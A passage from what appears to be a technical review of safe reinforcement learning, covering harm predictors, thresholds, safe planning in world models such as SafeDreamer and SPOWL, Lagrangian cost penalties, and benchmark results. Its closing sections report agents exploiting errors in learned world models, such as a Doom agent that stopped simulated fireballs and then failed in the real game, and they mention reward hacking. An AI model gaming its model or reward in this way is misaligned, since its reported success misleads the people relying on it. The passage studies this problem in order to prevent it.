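The protection covers only exact repeats. A robot that falls beside one wet patch learns nothing about a patch a metre away, and in a continuous world it will almost never be in exactly the same state twice. Shperberg and colleagues therefore assume a world of separate, countable states and a table of mistakes small enough to store. They suggest combining the table with a neural network that can generalise.

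They also assume that the agent learns at once which action was the mistake, but identifying that action is often the hardest part. If the robot's fall became unavoidable when it sped up ten steps earlier, a table that lists the final step as the mistake will rule out the wrong action. Shperberg and colleagues suggest that experts could find the cause afterwards, as investigators do for aviation accidents.

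### Training on data without accidents

Many real data sets contain almost no examples of harm because people intervene in time. Suppose an operator always stops the warehouse robot just before it reaches the edge. The log contains no falls, but in its last entries the robot is moving too fast to stop by itself. A predictor that treats every logged state as safe will learn that approaching the edge at that speed is safe.

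*Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a method called PROCO. A language model turns a written safety rule into a cost function, and a world model generates the missing unsafe examples.

1. The researchers train seven networks on the safe data to predict the next state, and keep the five most accurate as the world model.
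2. A language model, such as OpenAI's o4-mini, receives a description of the sensor readings, the safety rule and an instruction to be somewhat cautious. It writes a short program that labels any state safe or unsafe.
3. The researchers test the program on 100 real unsafe samples, all of which it should flag. It should also flag between 10 and 30 per cent of the safe data, which gives it a safety margin. If it fails either test, the language model sees the result and revises the program, up to ten times.
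4. The system starts from states in the safe data and simulates the policy's actions with some random variation. It keeps the rollouts that the program labels unsafe.
5. A critic learns from the real and simulated data which states still allow the agent to avoid harm. The agent then learns its policy from the original data, with the critic's estimates as a guide.

The critic in the last step estimates whether harm is avoidable, where an ordinary safety critic estimates how likely it is:

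**Q(s, a) = (1 − γ) · h(s) + γ · max{ h(s), V(s′) }**

Here h(s) is positive if the state is unsafe and zero or negative if it is safe. V(s′) is the lowest value that any action can achieve in the next state. For simulated steps, the system uses the worst prediction among its networks. A positive Q means harm will follow even if the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards.

The safety margin matters because the rollouts are one step long by default and can reach harm only from states right next to it. Widening the unsafe zone lets the critic detect danger earlier. In one task, the written rule defined anything within 0.3 metres of a hazard as unsafe. The first program used that distance and flagged 2 per cent of the safe data. The second used 0.6 metres and flagged 40 per cent, and the language model's final version used 0.45 metres.

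Xue and colleagues added PROCO to three existing algorithms and tested them on 17 simulated robot tasks, after removing all unsafe data from the training sets. They counted a task as safe if its normalised cost was at most 1.

| Algorithm | Safe tasks, alone → with PROCO | Mean cost | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| FISOR | 0 → 15 | 10.70 → 0.60 | 0.50 → 0.14 |
| CAPS | 1 → 12 | 4.96 → 0.69 | 0.38 → 0.11 |
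| LSPC | 2 → 8 | 6.99 → 1.44 | 0.38 → 0.19 |

The large gain in safety comes with a large loss of reward. Rewards are scaled so that 0 is the lowest in the data set and 1 the highest. With PROCO, FISOR scored 0.03 or less on six of the 17 tasks, so some of its safety may come from achieving very little. Removing the safety margin raised the reward only to 0.17, so the margin explains a small part of the loss.

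Every main component contributed to safety. Removing the world model raised FISOR's mean cost with PROCO from 0.60 to 1.27, and removing the request for caution raised it to 1.51. Longer rollouts also increased cost, because the world model's errors accumulated. Using five steps instead of one raised mean cost to 4.41, with almost all of the increase in the navigation tasks, where the world model was less accurate.

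### How much the language model has to know

In PROCO's experiments, people wrote the safety rule, including the 0.3-metre limit, and described what each sensor reading meant. The language model only had to translate the rule into code and choose a margin, a job that Xue and colleagues acknowledge a human expert could do. The experiments therefore do not test whether a language model can identify what is dangerous.

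This translation also needed checking. When the researchers used the language model's first program without feedback, mean cost was 1.45, compared with 0.60 with feedback. In a walking task with a speed limit of 2.34, a program with a 5 per cent margin caught 98 of 100 unsafe samples, and one with a 10 per cent margin caught 99. The sensor recorded the speed only at the end of each step, so the robot could exceed the limit in between. The language model could not have learned this from the written rule, but real unsafe samples showed it.

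Mean cost also differed by language model, at 0.61 with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.97 with DeepSeek R1. Newer models would probably make fewer coding errors, but better code still would not cover a hazard that the written rule leaves out.

The method also assumes that the sensor readings contain the relevant facts. If the warehouse robot cannot detect moisture, no program can label a wet patch unsafe. The target of flagging 10 to 30 per cent of safe data assumes that a fair share of the data lies close to danger. If the robot had only driven far from the dock, the program would have to label harmless places unsafe to meet the target.

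Researchers could test the language model's knowledge directly by withholding the safety rule, prompting the model to list the hazards, and comparing its list with accidents hidden from it.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose an agent takes a million actions, of which 100 are harmful. Its harm predictor has a recall of 99 per cent, so it flags 99 harmful actions and misses 1. It also flags 1 per cent of the 999,900 harmless actions, which adds 9,999 false alarms. About 1 per cent of its 10,098 alarms are therefore correct.

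This happens because harmless actions outnumber harmful ones by almost 10,000 to 1. Perfect recall would add only one real alarm. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01 per cent would leave about 100 false alarms, so roughly half of all alarms would be real.

The share of alarms that are real also falls as the agent becomes safer. In the Pong experiment by Saunders and colleagues, catastrophic attempts fell from one in 166 observations to about one in 100,000. If a predictor kept the error rates above throughout, its share of real alarms would fall from 37 per cent to 0.1 per cent.

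The mix of training examples can also make the scores misleading. Lipton and colleagues trained their fear model on half dangerous and half safe states, which helps a network learn a rare class. In such a mix, a score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 that an action is harmful. If only one action in 10,000 is harmful after deployment, the odds for the same score become 9 to 9,999, and the true probability is about 0.09 per cent.

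### Setting the threshold

An agent has to turn the score into a decision, usually by blocking every action above some threshold. The right threshold depends on what harm costs and what blocking costs. If H is the cost of the harm, F is what the agent gives up by taking a safe alternative, and p is the true probability of harm, the agent should block when:

**p × H > F, or p > F ÷ H**

The warehouse robot's figures are 50,000 for a fall and 2 for the detour, so the threshold is the break-even risk of 1 in 25,000. If the figure for blocking were 500, perhaps because a person had to inspect the robot, the threshold would be 1 in 100.

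The table applies both blocking costs to a million actions, 100 of which are harmful. The first row uses the predictor from the example above, and the other rows show invented results for the same predictor at higher thresholds.

| Threshold | Harms missed | Alarms | Share of alarms that are real | Total cost if blocking costs 2 | Total cost if blocking costs 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | 10,098 | 1% | 70,196 | 5,099,000 |
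| Medium | 10 | 1,090 | 8% | 502,180 | 1,045,000 |
| High | 30 | 170 | 41% | 1,500,340 | 1,585,000 |
| No predictor | 100 | 0 | – | 5,000,000 | 5,000,000 |

The low threshold is by far the best when the penalty for blocking is small, even though 99 per cent of its alarms are false. At a penalty of 500, it is slightly worse than having no predictor, and the medium threshold is best.

The rule requires a true probability, so engineers have to correct the scores of a predictor trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless actions. If one action in 10,000 is harmful in use, a true risk of 1 in 25,000 corresponds to a score of about 0.29, and a true risk of 1 in 100 to about 0.99. A default threshold of 0.5 would be wrong in both cases.

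Researchers often choose thresholds in other ways. Saunders and colleagues recommend starting with a very low threshold, which blocks many safe actions, and raising it until the agent can learn its task. Bharadhwaj and colleagues derive theirs from a permitted failure rate and tighten it when recent failures increase. *Safe Autonomous Racing via Approximate Reachability on Ego-vision* found that how well SQRL separated safe from unsafe states depended heavily on the threshold. In *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025) varied the point at which an agent's fear response begins and produced a range of avoidance behaviours that they compare to anxiety disorders.

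For very severe harms, the calculated threshold can be lower than any risk the predictor can measure. The robot would need about 75,000 trips without a fall to show with 95 per cent confidence that the short route's risk is below 1 in 25,000. If a fall could also kill someone and the designer set the penalty for a fall ten times higher, the robot would need about 750,000 trips.

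## How does an agent plan under a safety limit inside a learned world model?

A harm predictor with a threshold evaluates one action at a time, while a planner compares whole sequences of actions and can therefore reject a step that looks harmless but leads to harm later.

*SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) builds such a planner on DreamerV3, a general-purpose algorithm that learns a world model and trains its policy on imagined rollouts. Researchers often compare later systems with SafeDreamer.

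### One decision, from image to action

SafeDreamer's planner goes through these steps every time the agent has to act.

1. The world model compresses the latest camera image and its memory of earlier ones into a latent state.
2. The planner draws 500 sequences of 15 actions from a normal distribution, which has its own mean and spread for each step.
3. The world model rolls out every sequence and predicts the reward and cost of each step. A critic estimates the reward that would follow after the last step.
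4. The planner adds up each sequence's predicted cost, scales the sum to a full episode, and discards the sequence if the result is over the limit.
5. It takes the sequences with the highest predicted reward from those that remain, and resets the mean and spread of the distribution to match them. It then samples again, for six rounds in all.
6. It draws one sequence from the final distribution, carries out the first action and drops the rest. At the next step it starts again from a new image.

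One decision takes 500 × 15 × 6 = 45,000 simulated steps. If an episode lasts 1,000 steps and the cost limit is 2, a 15-step plan may have a predicted cost of at most 2 × 15 ÷ 1,000 = 0.03. The table applies this to the warehouse robot, using invented figures and a cost of 1 for each step the robot spends in a marked zone beside the dock.

| Plan | Predicted reward | Predicted cost, 15 steps | Scaled to 1,000 steps | Outcome |
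|---|---|---|---|---|
| Along the edge of the zone | 9.0 | 0.060 | 4.0 | discarded |
| Half a metre away | 8.4 | 0.024 | 1.6 | ranked first |
| Two metres away | 7.1 | 0.003 | 0.2 | ranked second |
| Stand still | 0.0 | 0.000 | 0.0 | ranked last |

If too few plans meet the limit, the planner ranks all of them by predicted cost and refines those with the lowest. It therefore acts even when every plan is over the limit, like a shield that permits the least unsafe action.

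The planner does not check the cost of the sequence it finally draws. If half the best plans pass a pillar on the left and half on the right, their mean runs straight into it. Further rounds usually settle on one side, but the method does not guarantee this.

Harm that depends on chance is harder to filter out. If the model simulates falls at random and all 500 sequences take the short route, there is about a 22 per cent chance that at least one rollout contains a fall. When one does, the planner discards that sequence but keeps the other 499, which take the same route. The planner therefore needs a model that outputs the probability of a fall directly.

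### Where to set the limit

A limit on each short plan can allow a lot of harm over a whole episode. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov, 2025) gives the example of a planner that looks three steps ahead and accepts a cost of up to 1 per plan. Over 200 steps, it could accumulate about 70 violations. SafeDreamer avoids this by scaling the cost to the full episode, but the scaled cost still excludes harm that begins after the last simulated step.

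Huang and colleagues tested a planner that used the simulator itself as its model, with a 15-step horizon and no critic to estimate later costs. The planner struggled to stay safe in a task with moving obstacles, possibly in part because it sampled only 150 sequences.

Adding a cost critic lets the planner account for costs beyond its planning horizon, but it slows learning early in training. Latyshev and colleagues found that the critic's cost estimates start high because the policy is still unsafe. The planner then rejects most plans, and the agent learns little until the estimates fall below the limit. Without the critic, the agent learned faster but needed limits as low as 0.01 to stay safe, and it lost much of its reward under those limits.

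A limit of zero fails for a similar reason. A learned cost model gives small positive estimates even for completely safe states, so hardly any plan would pass. Huang and colleagues therefore set their limit to 2.

Latyshev and colleagues use a moving limit in their system, SPOWL. The planner first rolls out the current policy several times and averages the predicted rewards and costs. It then accepts only plans that earn at least the average reward at no more than the average cost. The limit tightens as the policy becomes safer. But because the limit is relative to the current policy, the planner can accept a dangerous plan while that policy is still dangerous.

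### Putting a price on cost

The Lagrangian method replaces the limit with a price, written λ, which the agent pays for each unit of cost. The agent maximises reward minus λ times cost, and a separate rule adjusts the price. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* gives the basic rule as:

**new λ = max(0, λ + η × (average cost − d))**

Here d is the cost limit, and η sets how quickly the Lagrange multiplier changes. The multiplier rises while the cost is above d and falls while the cost is below it.

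The warehouse robot's short route has a reward of 10 and an expected cost of 25, and its long route has a reward of 8 and no cost. Suppose d is 5 and η is 0.0015, and each round includes enough trips to measure the average cost accurately.

| Round | Price λ | Short route's value, 10 − 25λ | Route taken | Average cost | Change in price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10.00 | short | 25 | +0.0300 |
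| 2 | 0.0300 | 9.25 | short | 25 | +0.0300 |
| 3 | 0.0600 | 8.50 | short | 25 | +0.0300 |
| 4 | 0.0900 | 7.75 | long | 0 | −0.0075 |
| 5 | 0.0825 | 7.94 | long | 0 | −0.0075 |
| 6 | 0.0750 | 8.13 | short | 25 | +0.0300 |

After this, the robot takes the short route in one round out of five, so its average cost is exactly 5. The penalty weight keeps swinging around 0.08, where the two routes are equally attractive, and the robot meets its limit only on average.

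With fewer trips per round, the penalty weight depends on luck. A round of 100 short trips has a 95 per cent chance of no fall, which leaves the weight at zero. One fall raises the average cost to 500 and the weight to 0.74, and the robot then avoids the dock for 89 rounds before trying the short route again.

Engineers can make the Lagrange multiplier, the weight on cost, respond better in several ways. A PID Lagrangian, named after a standard type of industrial controller, also reacts to past costs and to how fast cost is rising, which reduces the swings. An augmented Lagrangian adds a penalty that grows with the square of the amount by which cost exceeds the limit. The update can also use the average cost of only the worst runs, and *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* proves that this signal is never weaker than the overall average. For the robot's short route, the average cost is 2,500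 over the worst 1 per cent of trips and 25 over all trips.

One version of SafeDreamer combines planning with a penalty weight, λ. It keeps the planner's safety limit and ranks the plans that meet it by reward minus λ times long-term cost, updating λ from costs the agent has actually incurred. Another version skips planning at decision time and trains a policy on 15-step rollouts, with a λ that depends on predicted costs. That makes decisions much faster, but falls don't raise λ if the world model never predicts them.

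All these versions still limit only the expected cost, and *Physical AI* (2026) warns that estimation errors can push even that over the limit.

### A penalty large enough to rule out harm

An older approach uses a fixed penalty so large that no reward can make up for it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) calculates how large the penalty must be and builds an algorithm around the result, called Safe Model-Based Policy Optimization (SMBPO).

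The size depends on H*, the largest number of steps that can pass between harm becoming unavoidable and the harm itself. For a car heading towards a pedestrian, H* is roughly the time needed to stop.

In their model, an agent that reaches an unsafe state stays there forever and receives −C at every step. An agent that takes an unsafe action can earn at most the highest reward, r_max, for H* steps before this begins. An agent that stays safe earns at least the lowest reward, r_min, at every step. With a discount factor γ, the safe choice is always worth more if:

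**C > (r_max − r_min) ÷ γ^H* − r_max**

If rewards lie between 0 and 10, γ is 0.99, and harm follows within 10 steps of becoming unavoidable, the penalty C must exceed about 1.06. This small penalty is enough because it repeats forever and adds up to about 106. The threshold rises to 17.3 for a delay of 100 steps and about 1,512 for 500 steps, because discounting shrinks later penalties.

The formula doesn't depend on how bad the harm is. It only has to make harm worse than any safe alternative, and the proof relies on strong assumptions to achieve this:

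- An engineer has listed every unsafe state, although not the states from which harm is unavoidable.
- The same action in the same state always has the same result.
- The learned model predicts a set of possible next states that always includes the true one, and the agent plans for the worst of them.
- Even under that worst case, some action is worth at least as much as earning the lowest reward forever.

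The warehouse robot violates the second assumption because its falls are random. Thomas and colleagues sketch an extension for random outcomes but do not test it. With the same reward range, a 10-step delay and a one-in-2,000 chance of a fall, the required C rises from about 1.06 to about 22,100. This assumes the long route carries no risk of a fall. If that route carried a risk of one in 2,100, no penalty would satisfy their condition, because the two risks would be too close.

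Their practical algorithm also departs from the theory. It trains several networks to predict the next state, but nothing ensures that the true state is among their predictions. It also averages over the networks instead of planning for the worst prediction, because planning for the worst made the agent too cautious to explore. The proof therefore doesn't cover the algorithm they tested.

In experiments with four simulated walking and running robots, SMBPO still matched or exceeded the rewards of four model-free methods, including Recovery RL and SQRL, with a fraction of their violations. A violation meant falling over or, for one robot, touching the ground with its head. Raising C reduced violations further but slowed learning.

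### Results on Safety-Gymnasium

Results for most recent systems come from a shared set of simulated tasks called *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). In the Goal tasks, a robot drives to a series of targets. In the Push tasks it moves a box, and in the Button tasks it presses the correct buttons while other objects move around. A higher number in a task's name means more obstacles. Each step on which the agent breaks a rule usually adds a cost of 1, and an episode typically lasts 1,000 steps.

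On five of these tasks, with camera images as input, SafeDreamer earned about as much reward as LAMBDA, an earlier world-model method, and incurred 94.3 per cent less cost. In *FOSP*, Cao, Xin and colleagues (2025) later compared SafeDreamer with their own system, which learns first from recorded data and then from 0.5 million steps of practice. Each cell in the table gives reward, then cost per episode.

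| Task | FOSP | SafeDreamer with planning | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 21.5 / 0.2 | 20.1 / 0.6 | 22.3 / 45 | 19.5 / 29 |
| PointGoal2 | 13.5 / 0.23 | 13.0 / 1.7 | 13.8 / 51 | 1.8 / 30 |
| PointPush1 | 13.2 / 0.1 | 8.1 / 0.7 | 3.7 / 35 | 2.9 / 26 |
| PointButton1 | 18.1 / 2.1 | 12.4 / 5.5 | 17.1 / 76 | 5.3 / 25 |
| CarGoal2 | 14.5 / 0.07 | 11.2 / 0.34 | 15.5 / 52 | 7.8 / 28 |

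CPO (Constrained Policy Optimization) and PPO-Lagrangian, which are model-free, trained for 10 million steps, while SafeDreamer trained for 0.5 million. Part of the difference in cost comes from the targets, because researchers usually give model-free methods a cost limit of 25 on this benchmark, and PPO-Lagrangian ended up close to it.

But a lower limit alone does not close the gap. When Latyshev and colleagues ran PPO-Lagrangian with a limit of 2, its cost was still between 13 and 44 on the four tasks with the simple Point robot. They tested SPOWL on seven tasks, with 5 million training steps and sensor readings instead of images. TD-MPC2, the planner on which they based SPOWL's world model, does not account for cost.

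| Task | SPOWL | SafeDreamer | PPO-Lagrangian, limit 25 | TD-MPC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 26.9 / 1.5 | 12.0 / 10.3 | 14.5 / 19.7 | 27.5 / 52.3 |
| PointGoal2 | 13.7 / 4.8 | 5.2 / 0 | 2.0 / 33.7 | 27.4 / 179.0 |
| PointPush1 | 18.7 / 1.8 | 12.5 / 7.3 | 4.4 / 24.2 | 20.8 / 34.2 |
| PointButton1 | 10.0 / 5.4 | 0.1 / 0.3 | 3.7 / 33.6 | 33.4 / 103.3 |
| CarGoal1 | 31.3 / 1.0 | 6.6 / 0 | 18.4 / 30.5 | 34.8 / 51.2 |
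| DoggoGoal1 | 19.0 / 0.3 | 1.1 / 0 | 0 / 21.8 | 27.9 / 72.6 |
| AntGoal1 | 38.9 / 2.0 | 0.2 / 0 | 5.1 / 23.6 | 61.0 / 70.9 |

SPOWL looks only three steps ahead. At each step, it takes the planned action only if its critics rate that action at least as good, on both reward and cost, as the one its trained policy would choose. Planning supplied more than 60 per cent of the actions. It helped most where the robot had to move objects, while the policy did better with Doggo, a four-legged robot that is hard to control. Under the safety limit, SPOWL earned nearly as much reward as TD-MPC2 in PointGoal1 but about 70 per cent less in PointButton1.

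SafeDreamer's zeros in the lower rows are not a success. In AntGoal1, it never began learning properly because it needs episodes longer than 16 steps, and the task can end sooner. Its results also differ widely between the two tables. In PointGoal1, it scored 20.1 with a cost of 0.6 in one and 12.0 with a cost of 10.3 in the other. The two comparisons used different inputs and training times, and in each the researchers were comparing SafeDreamer with a system of their own.

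The same two systems differ in whether the world model needs to learn to reconstruct its observations. When Huang and colleagues stopped training SafeDreamer's model to reconstruct camera images, safety cost did not fall. When Latyshev and colleagues added reconstruction to SPOWL, reward fell and safety did not improve. A likely reason is that SPOWL's sensors already measure distances to nearby objects, whereas SafeDreamer has to extract them from pixels.

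*Nightmare Dreamer* (Oseni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler rule to switch between two policies. One pursues reward, and the other minimises cost while imitating the first. Before each action, the system rolls out the reward policy in its world model and adds up the predicted cost. If the total exceeds the budget, the safe policy chooses the action instead, and the system does not check that choice with a rollout.

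Oseni and colleagues tested the system on two tasks, PointCircle1 and CarCircle1, where a robot circles an area and each step outside a boundary counts as a violation. In their learning curves, violations stay near zero and reward rises faster than for model-free baselines. The system trained for 1 million steps and the baselines for 10 million. They did not compare it with SafeDreamer or any other model-based method. Their printed rule for updating the penalty weight on violations has the opposite sign from the usual one, so it would lower the weight when violations exceed the limit. This is probably a misprint.

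*Learning Reward–Cost Balance in Safe RL via Score-Based World Models* (ICML 2026) replaces the penalty weight on harm with a learned score. Its system, USB-RL, compares pairs of long-term outcomes and learns that more reward is better and more harm, which the paper calls cost, is worse. During planning, it removes unsafe imagined actions and then ranks the rest by score. The paper reports strong rewards and substantially fewer violations than earlier methods on robot-control and driving benchmarks. But these two preferences don't determine how to rank a plan with both more reward and more harm, and the system has no human labels for how much harm a given reward is worth.

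### What "nearly zero cost" measures

In these benchmarks, cost mostly counts frequent, mild events. *AutoCost* (2023) describes the hazards in the original Safety Gym as "non-physical" areas. The robot can drive through them, incurring a cost while it is inside. Other costs come from touching a pillar or nudging a vase. The agent can break these rules thousands of times during training, so its cost model has plenty of examples to learn from.

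SPOWL's final safety cost in PointGoal1, 1.5 per episode, also excludes the cost accumulated during training. That cost averaged 0.0133 per step, or about 66,500 over 5 million steps. Latyshev and colleagues acknowledge that early violations remain a problem for real-world use.

Even a low final count of safety violations can include serious failures. Huang and colleagues also tested SafeDreamer in a driving simulator, counting one violation for each step on which the car hit something or left the road. SafeDreamer reached its destination in all ten tests but averaged 2.2 violations per drive, which would be a very bad record for a real car.

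An average over a few episodes is a poor measure of rare events. Huang and colleagues average over ten evaluation episodes, which would have only a 0.5 per cent chance of including an accident that happens once in 2,000 episodes. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, measure the average cost of the worst 10 per cent of episodes to identify policies that meet the limit on average but exceed it in their worst episodes. *SafeDojo* (2026), which trains robots that follow language instructions inside a world model, counts a run as a safe success only if the robot completes the task without any collision cost.

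Tests with rare penalties are closer to the warehouse robot's problem. *Extreme Risk Mitigation in Reinforcement Learning using Extreme Value Theory* (2023) modified a Safety Gym task by placing a large hazard on the direct path to the goal and penalising the robot only rarely for entering it.

Results also get worse outside simulation. Cao and colleagues trained a real robot arm to reach targets without hitting obstacles, then tested it with new obstacles. It hit them in 50 to 60 per cent of tests, and in 20 to 30 per cent after further practice, with 20 tests for each of three tasks. In simulation, the same method had an average cost of 0.54 per episode.

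Even a perfect planner can cause severe harm if its limit is too loose. A limit of 0.001 falls per trip permits the warehouse robot's short route, just as it did with a shield. Over 10,000 trips, the short route gains 20,000 in reward but leads to about five falls, which lose 250,000. A Lagrange multiplier would not help, because the fall rate stays below the limit and the multiplier drops to zero.

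With a limit of 0.0001, a planner that checks each trip separately rejects the short route, but a policy that only has to meet the limit on average can still take it on one trip in five. A fixed penalty of more than 4,000 per fall would keep the robot off the short route entirely, if its world model estimates the risk of a fall correctly.

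## What goes wrong when a planner relies on an imperfect model?

If the warehouse robot's world model doesn't predict the fall, the short route appears to meet every safety limit. Most errors in a world model are much smaller, but planning can magnify them because the planner feeds the model's predictions back into the model and searches many plans for the one that looks best.

### How errors compound over a rollout

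Each step of a rollout starts from the state the model predicted for the step before, so it starts from a slightly wrong place. *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) proves a limit on the total error when chance plays no part. Suppose each single prediction is off by at most e, and the real dynamics multiply the distance between two states by at most L per step. After k steps, the error is at most:

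**e × (1 + L + L² + … + L^(k−1))**

The table shows this limit for a robot's predicted position when e is 1 centimetre.

| L | After 5 steps | After 10 steps | After 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3.4 cm | 4.5 cm | 4.9 cm |
| 1 | 5 cm | 10 cm | 20 cm |
| 1.2 | 7.4 cm | 26 cm | 187 cm |

If the robot steers back towards a painted line, L is below 1 and old errors fade. If small differences in position grow, as they might on a slippery slope, errors grow too. The limit also assumes that single predictions stay equally accurate, but a drifting rollout can reach states the training data never covered.

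*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) compares the probabilities of future states in a model and in reality, for a world with chance events. If the model misplaces at most a share δ of the probability at each step, the two distributions overlap by at least (1 − δ)^t after t steps. With δ at 1 per cent, the guaranteed overlap is 90 per cent after 10 steps and 37 per cent after 100.

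An agent can limit the drift by looking only a few steps ahead and planning again from each new observation. In *HaM-World* (2026), the best planning horizon on four control tasks was between 6 and 14 steps. At 20 steps, reward on three of the tasks was 8.8 to 85.8 per cent lower than at the system's usual 6 steps.

A short planning horizon also causes failures. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) tested a planner that used the real simulator as its model, with five-step rollouts. The planner's success rate was 92 per cent when the target was 5 steps away and 41 per cent when it was 20 steps away.

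### Why search favours overestimated plans

A plan's predicted value is its true value plus an error. A planner that picks the plan with the highest predicted value tends to pick one whose value the model overestimates, even if the errors average zero over all plans. Economists call this the winner's curse, because the winner of an auction is often the bidder who overestimated the prize the most. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) points out that this can happen even when the model is highly accurate on its training data.

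*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for the best-looking of K candidates. If errors common to all candidates average zero, it is:

**expected overestimate = (1 − h²) × σ × κ(K)**

Here σ is the standard deviation of the predicted values, and h² is the share of their variance that comes from real differences between candidates. κ(K) is the expected maximum of K draws from a standard normal distribution, about 1.54 for 10 draws and 3.04 for 500. If σ is 1 and half the variance is error (h² = 0.5), the planner overestimates its chosen plan by 0.77 on average with 10 candidates and by 1.52 with 500.

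In this formula, the plan's true value also rises with K, by h² × σ × κ(K), so a larger search still helps. A larger search does damage when it can reach plans for which the model's errors are much larger than usual.

In *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018), an agent exploited errors in a learned model of the game Doom, where it had to dodge fireballs for up to 2,100 time steps. It found ways of moving that stopped the model's monsters from firing or made fireballs vanish as they formed. It survived an average of 2,086 steps in the model but only 193 in the real game, fewer than the 210 steps an agent survived by moving at random. Training in a more random version of the model raised its average in the real game to 1,092.

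Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured how exploitation develops during a single search. Their planner searches much as SafeDreamer's does, with 300 action sequences in each of 30 rounds, but it favours those that the model predicts will end closest to the goal. In the Wall task, where the agent must go through a door to another room, they carried out the best plan after every round. Success peaked at 56 per cent after 11 rounds and fell to 39 per cent after 30, while the predicted distance to the goal kept shrinking.

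At round 10, 85 per cent of the predicted difference between two candidates appeared in the real outcomes. By round 20 this fell to 44 per cent, so the planner was choosing mostly on model error. The researchers traced the error to the training data, where recorded positions showed the agent moving half as far as it did in the images. The model had passed its usual accuracy check. The planner later lost 52 per cent of the problems it had solved, and retraining the model on corrected positions cut this to 5 per cent.

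Tian and colleagues tested thirteen combinations of model, task and planner. In seven, the final plan failed on 14 to 68 per cent of the problems that an earlier plan had solved, compared with at most 8 per cent in the other six. Planning again also helped. Success on Wall reached 88 per cent with 10-round searches and a second plan after the first, although replanning cannot undo a failure such as a robot's fall.

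A model can judge ordinary plans fairly well but be useless for judging plans that a search has optimised against it. In *CriticJEPA*, Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026) used a model to pick the best of eight plans for a simulated walking robot. It succeeded 27 per cent of the time when the plans were recorded action sequences, and 12 per cent, no better than chance, when they were optimised against its own predictions.

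*Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) separates the effect of search from the effect of the model. Searching harder lowered the true reward on all but one task when the planner used a learned estimate of reward, but it maintained or improved the result on all but one task when the planner used the true reward function.

More powerful search doesn't always exploit the model more. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compared several planners, and all of them overestimated the reward of their plans by about 2 points at a ten-step horizon. It found no evidence that a planner combining gradients with sampling exploited the model more than sampling alone.

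### Choosing among candidate moves in Diplomacy

A planner can also overrate its choice because the model leaves out what other people will do. In *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this with the board game Diplomacy, in which seven players try to capture supply centres on a map of Europe. The players write orders for their armies and fleets in secret, and all the orders take effect at once.

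The researchers trained language models on records of human games to predict the next board. In each movement phase, their agent generated several candidate sets of orders, and the language model predicted the board that would result from each. The agent then chose the set with the best predicted result, measured mainly in supply centres.

When the language model also received the other players' orders, the agent gained more centres as the number of candidates grew. With ten candidates, it did nearly as well as an agent that evaluated them using the game's real rules. When the model received only the agent's own orders, extra candidates brought almost no benefit. As the number of candidates rose to 32, the predicted gain of the chosen orders kept growing, but the realised gain did not.

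Whole plans showed a similar gap. A plan counted as successful if, after ten phases, the agent had at least as many centres as it started with.

| What the model received | Success inside the model | Success when replayed in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| All players' orders | 55.8% | 50.8% |
| Only the agent's orders | 82.8% | 41.2% |

An agent that played directly in the real game succeeded 65 per cent of the time. Part of its advantage over a replayed plan was that it could respond to each new board.

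With more training data, the models learned the rules but not how to predict the opponents' orders. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 320,000 examples predicted the whole next board correctly 93.8 per cent of the time when given every player's orders, but only 24.4 per cent of the time when given just the agent's. The opponents in the planning tests were a fixed program, so the gap could differ against people.

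### When two models rank policies in opposite orders

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives model exploitation a formal definition. Let J_T(π) be the expected total discounted reward of policy π when the world follows transition model T. Two transition models T and T′ are exploitable if the agent's set of policies contains some π and π′ for which:

**J_T(π) > J_T(π′) and J_T′(π′) > J_T′(π)**

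In the warehouse robot example, T is the real world and T′ is a model that leaves out falls. The policy π always takes the long route, and π′ always takes the short one. The long route is worth 23 more per trip in the real world, but the short route is worth 2 more in the model.

The main theorem applies to any set of policies that contains an open set. This roughly means that the agent can adjust its action probabilities slightly in any direction and still have a permitted policy. If two models rank the policies in such a set differently, and neither gives every policy the same value, then they must put at least two policies in opposite orders, which makes them exploitable. They can't differ only in ties, where one model gives equal value to two policies that the other separates.

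The proof compares the direction in which each model's value rises fastest as the action probabilities change. If these directions differ for some policy, a small change to that policy can raise its value in one model and lower it in the other, so the policies before and after the change form a reversed pair. If the directions agree throughout the open set, they agree for all policies, because value is a ratio of polynomials in the action probabilities, and the two models' rankings are therefore identical.

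Restricting the agent to good policies doesn't avoid the problem, because the theorem also applies to the set of all policies within any fixed margin of the best.

A designer might instead limit the agent to a short, finite list of policies. This can partly prevent reward hacking, in which a faulty reward function reverses the correct ranking of two policies. Skalse and colleagues proved in 2022 that, for almost any finite list, there is a different reward function that reverses no pair, though it may rank some policies as equal.

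*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows that a harmless transition model that ranks policies differently from the true one does not always exist. Its counterexample has two states, each with one action that earns a reward, and three policies, which choose the rewarded action in both states, in one state or in neither. The policies rank in that order however the world moves between the two states, so every transition model gives the same ranking.

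No model error can mislead an agent with that list. The example disproves only the general guarantee, and it is still unknown which finite lists have a guarantee. A short list is not enough by itself, since the robot's two policies form a reversed pair.

### How far ahead is it safe to plan?

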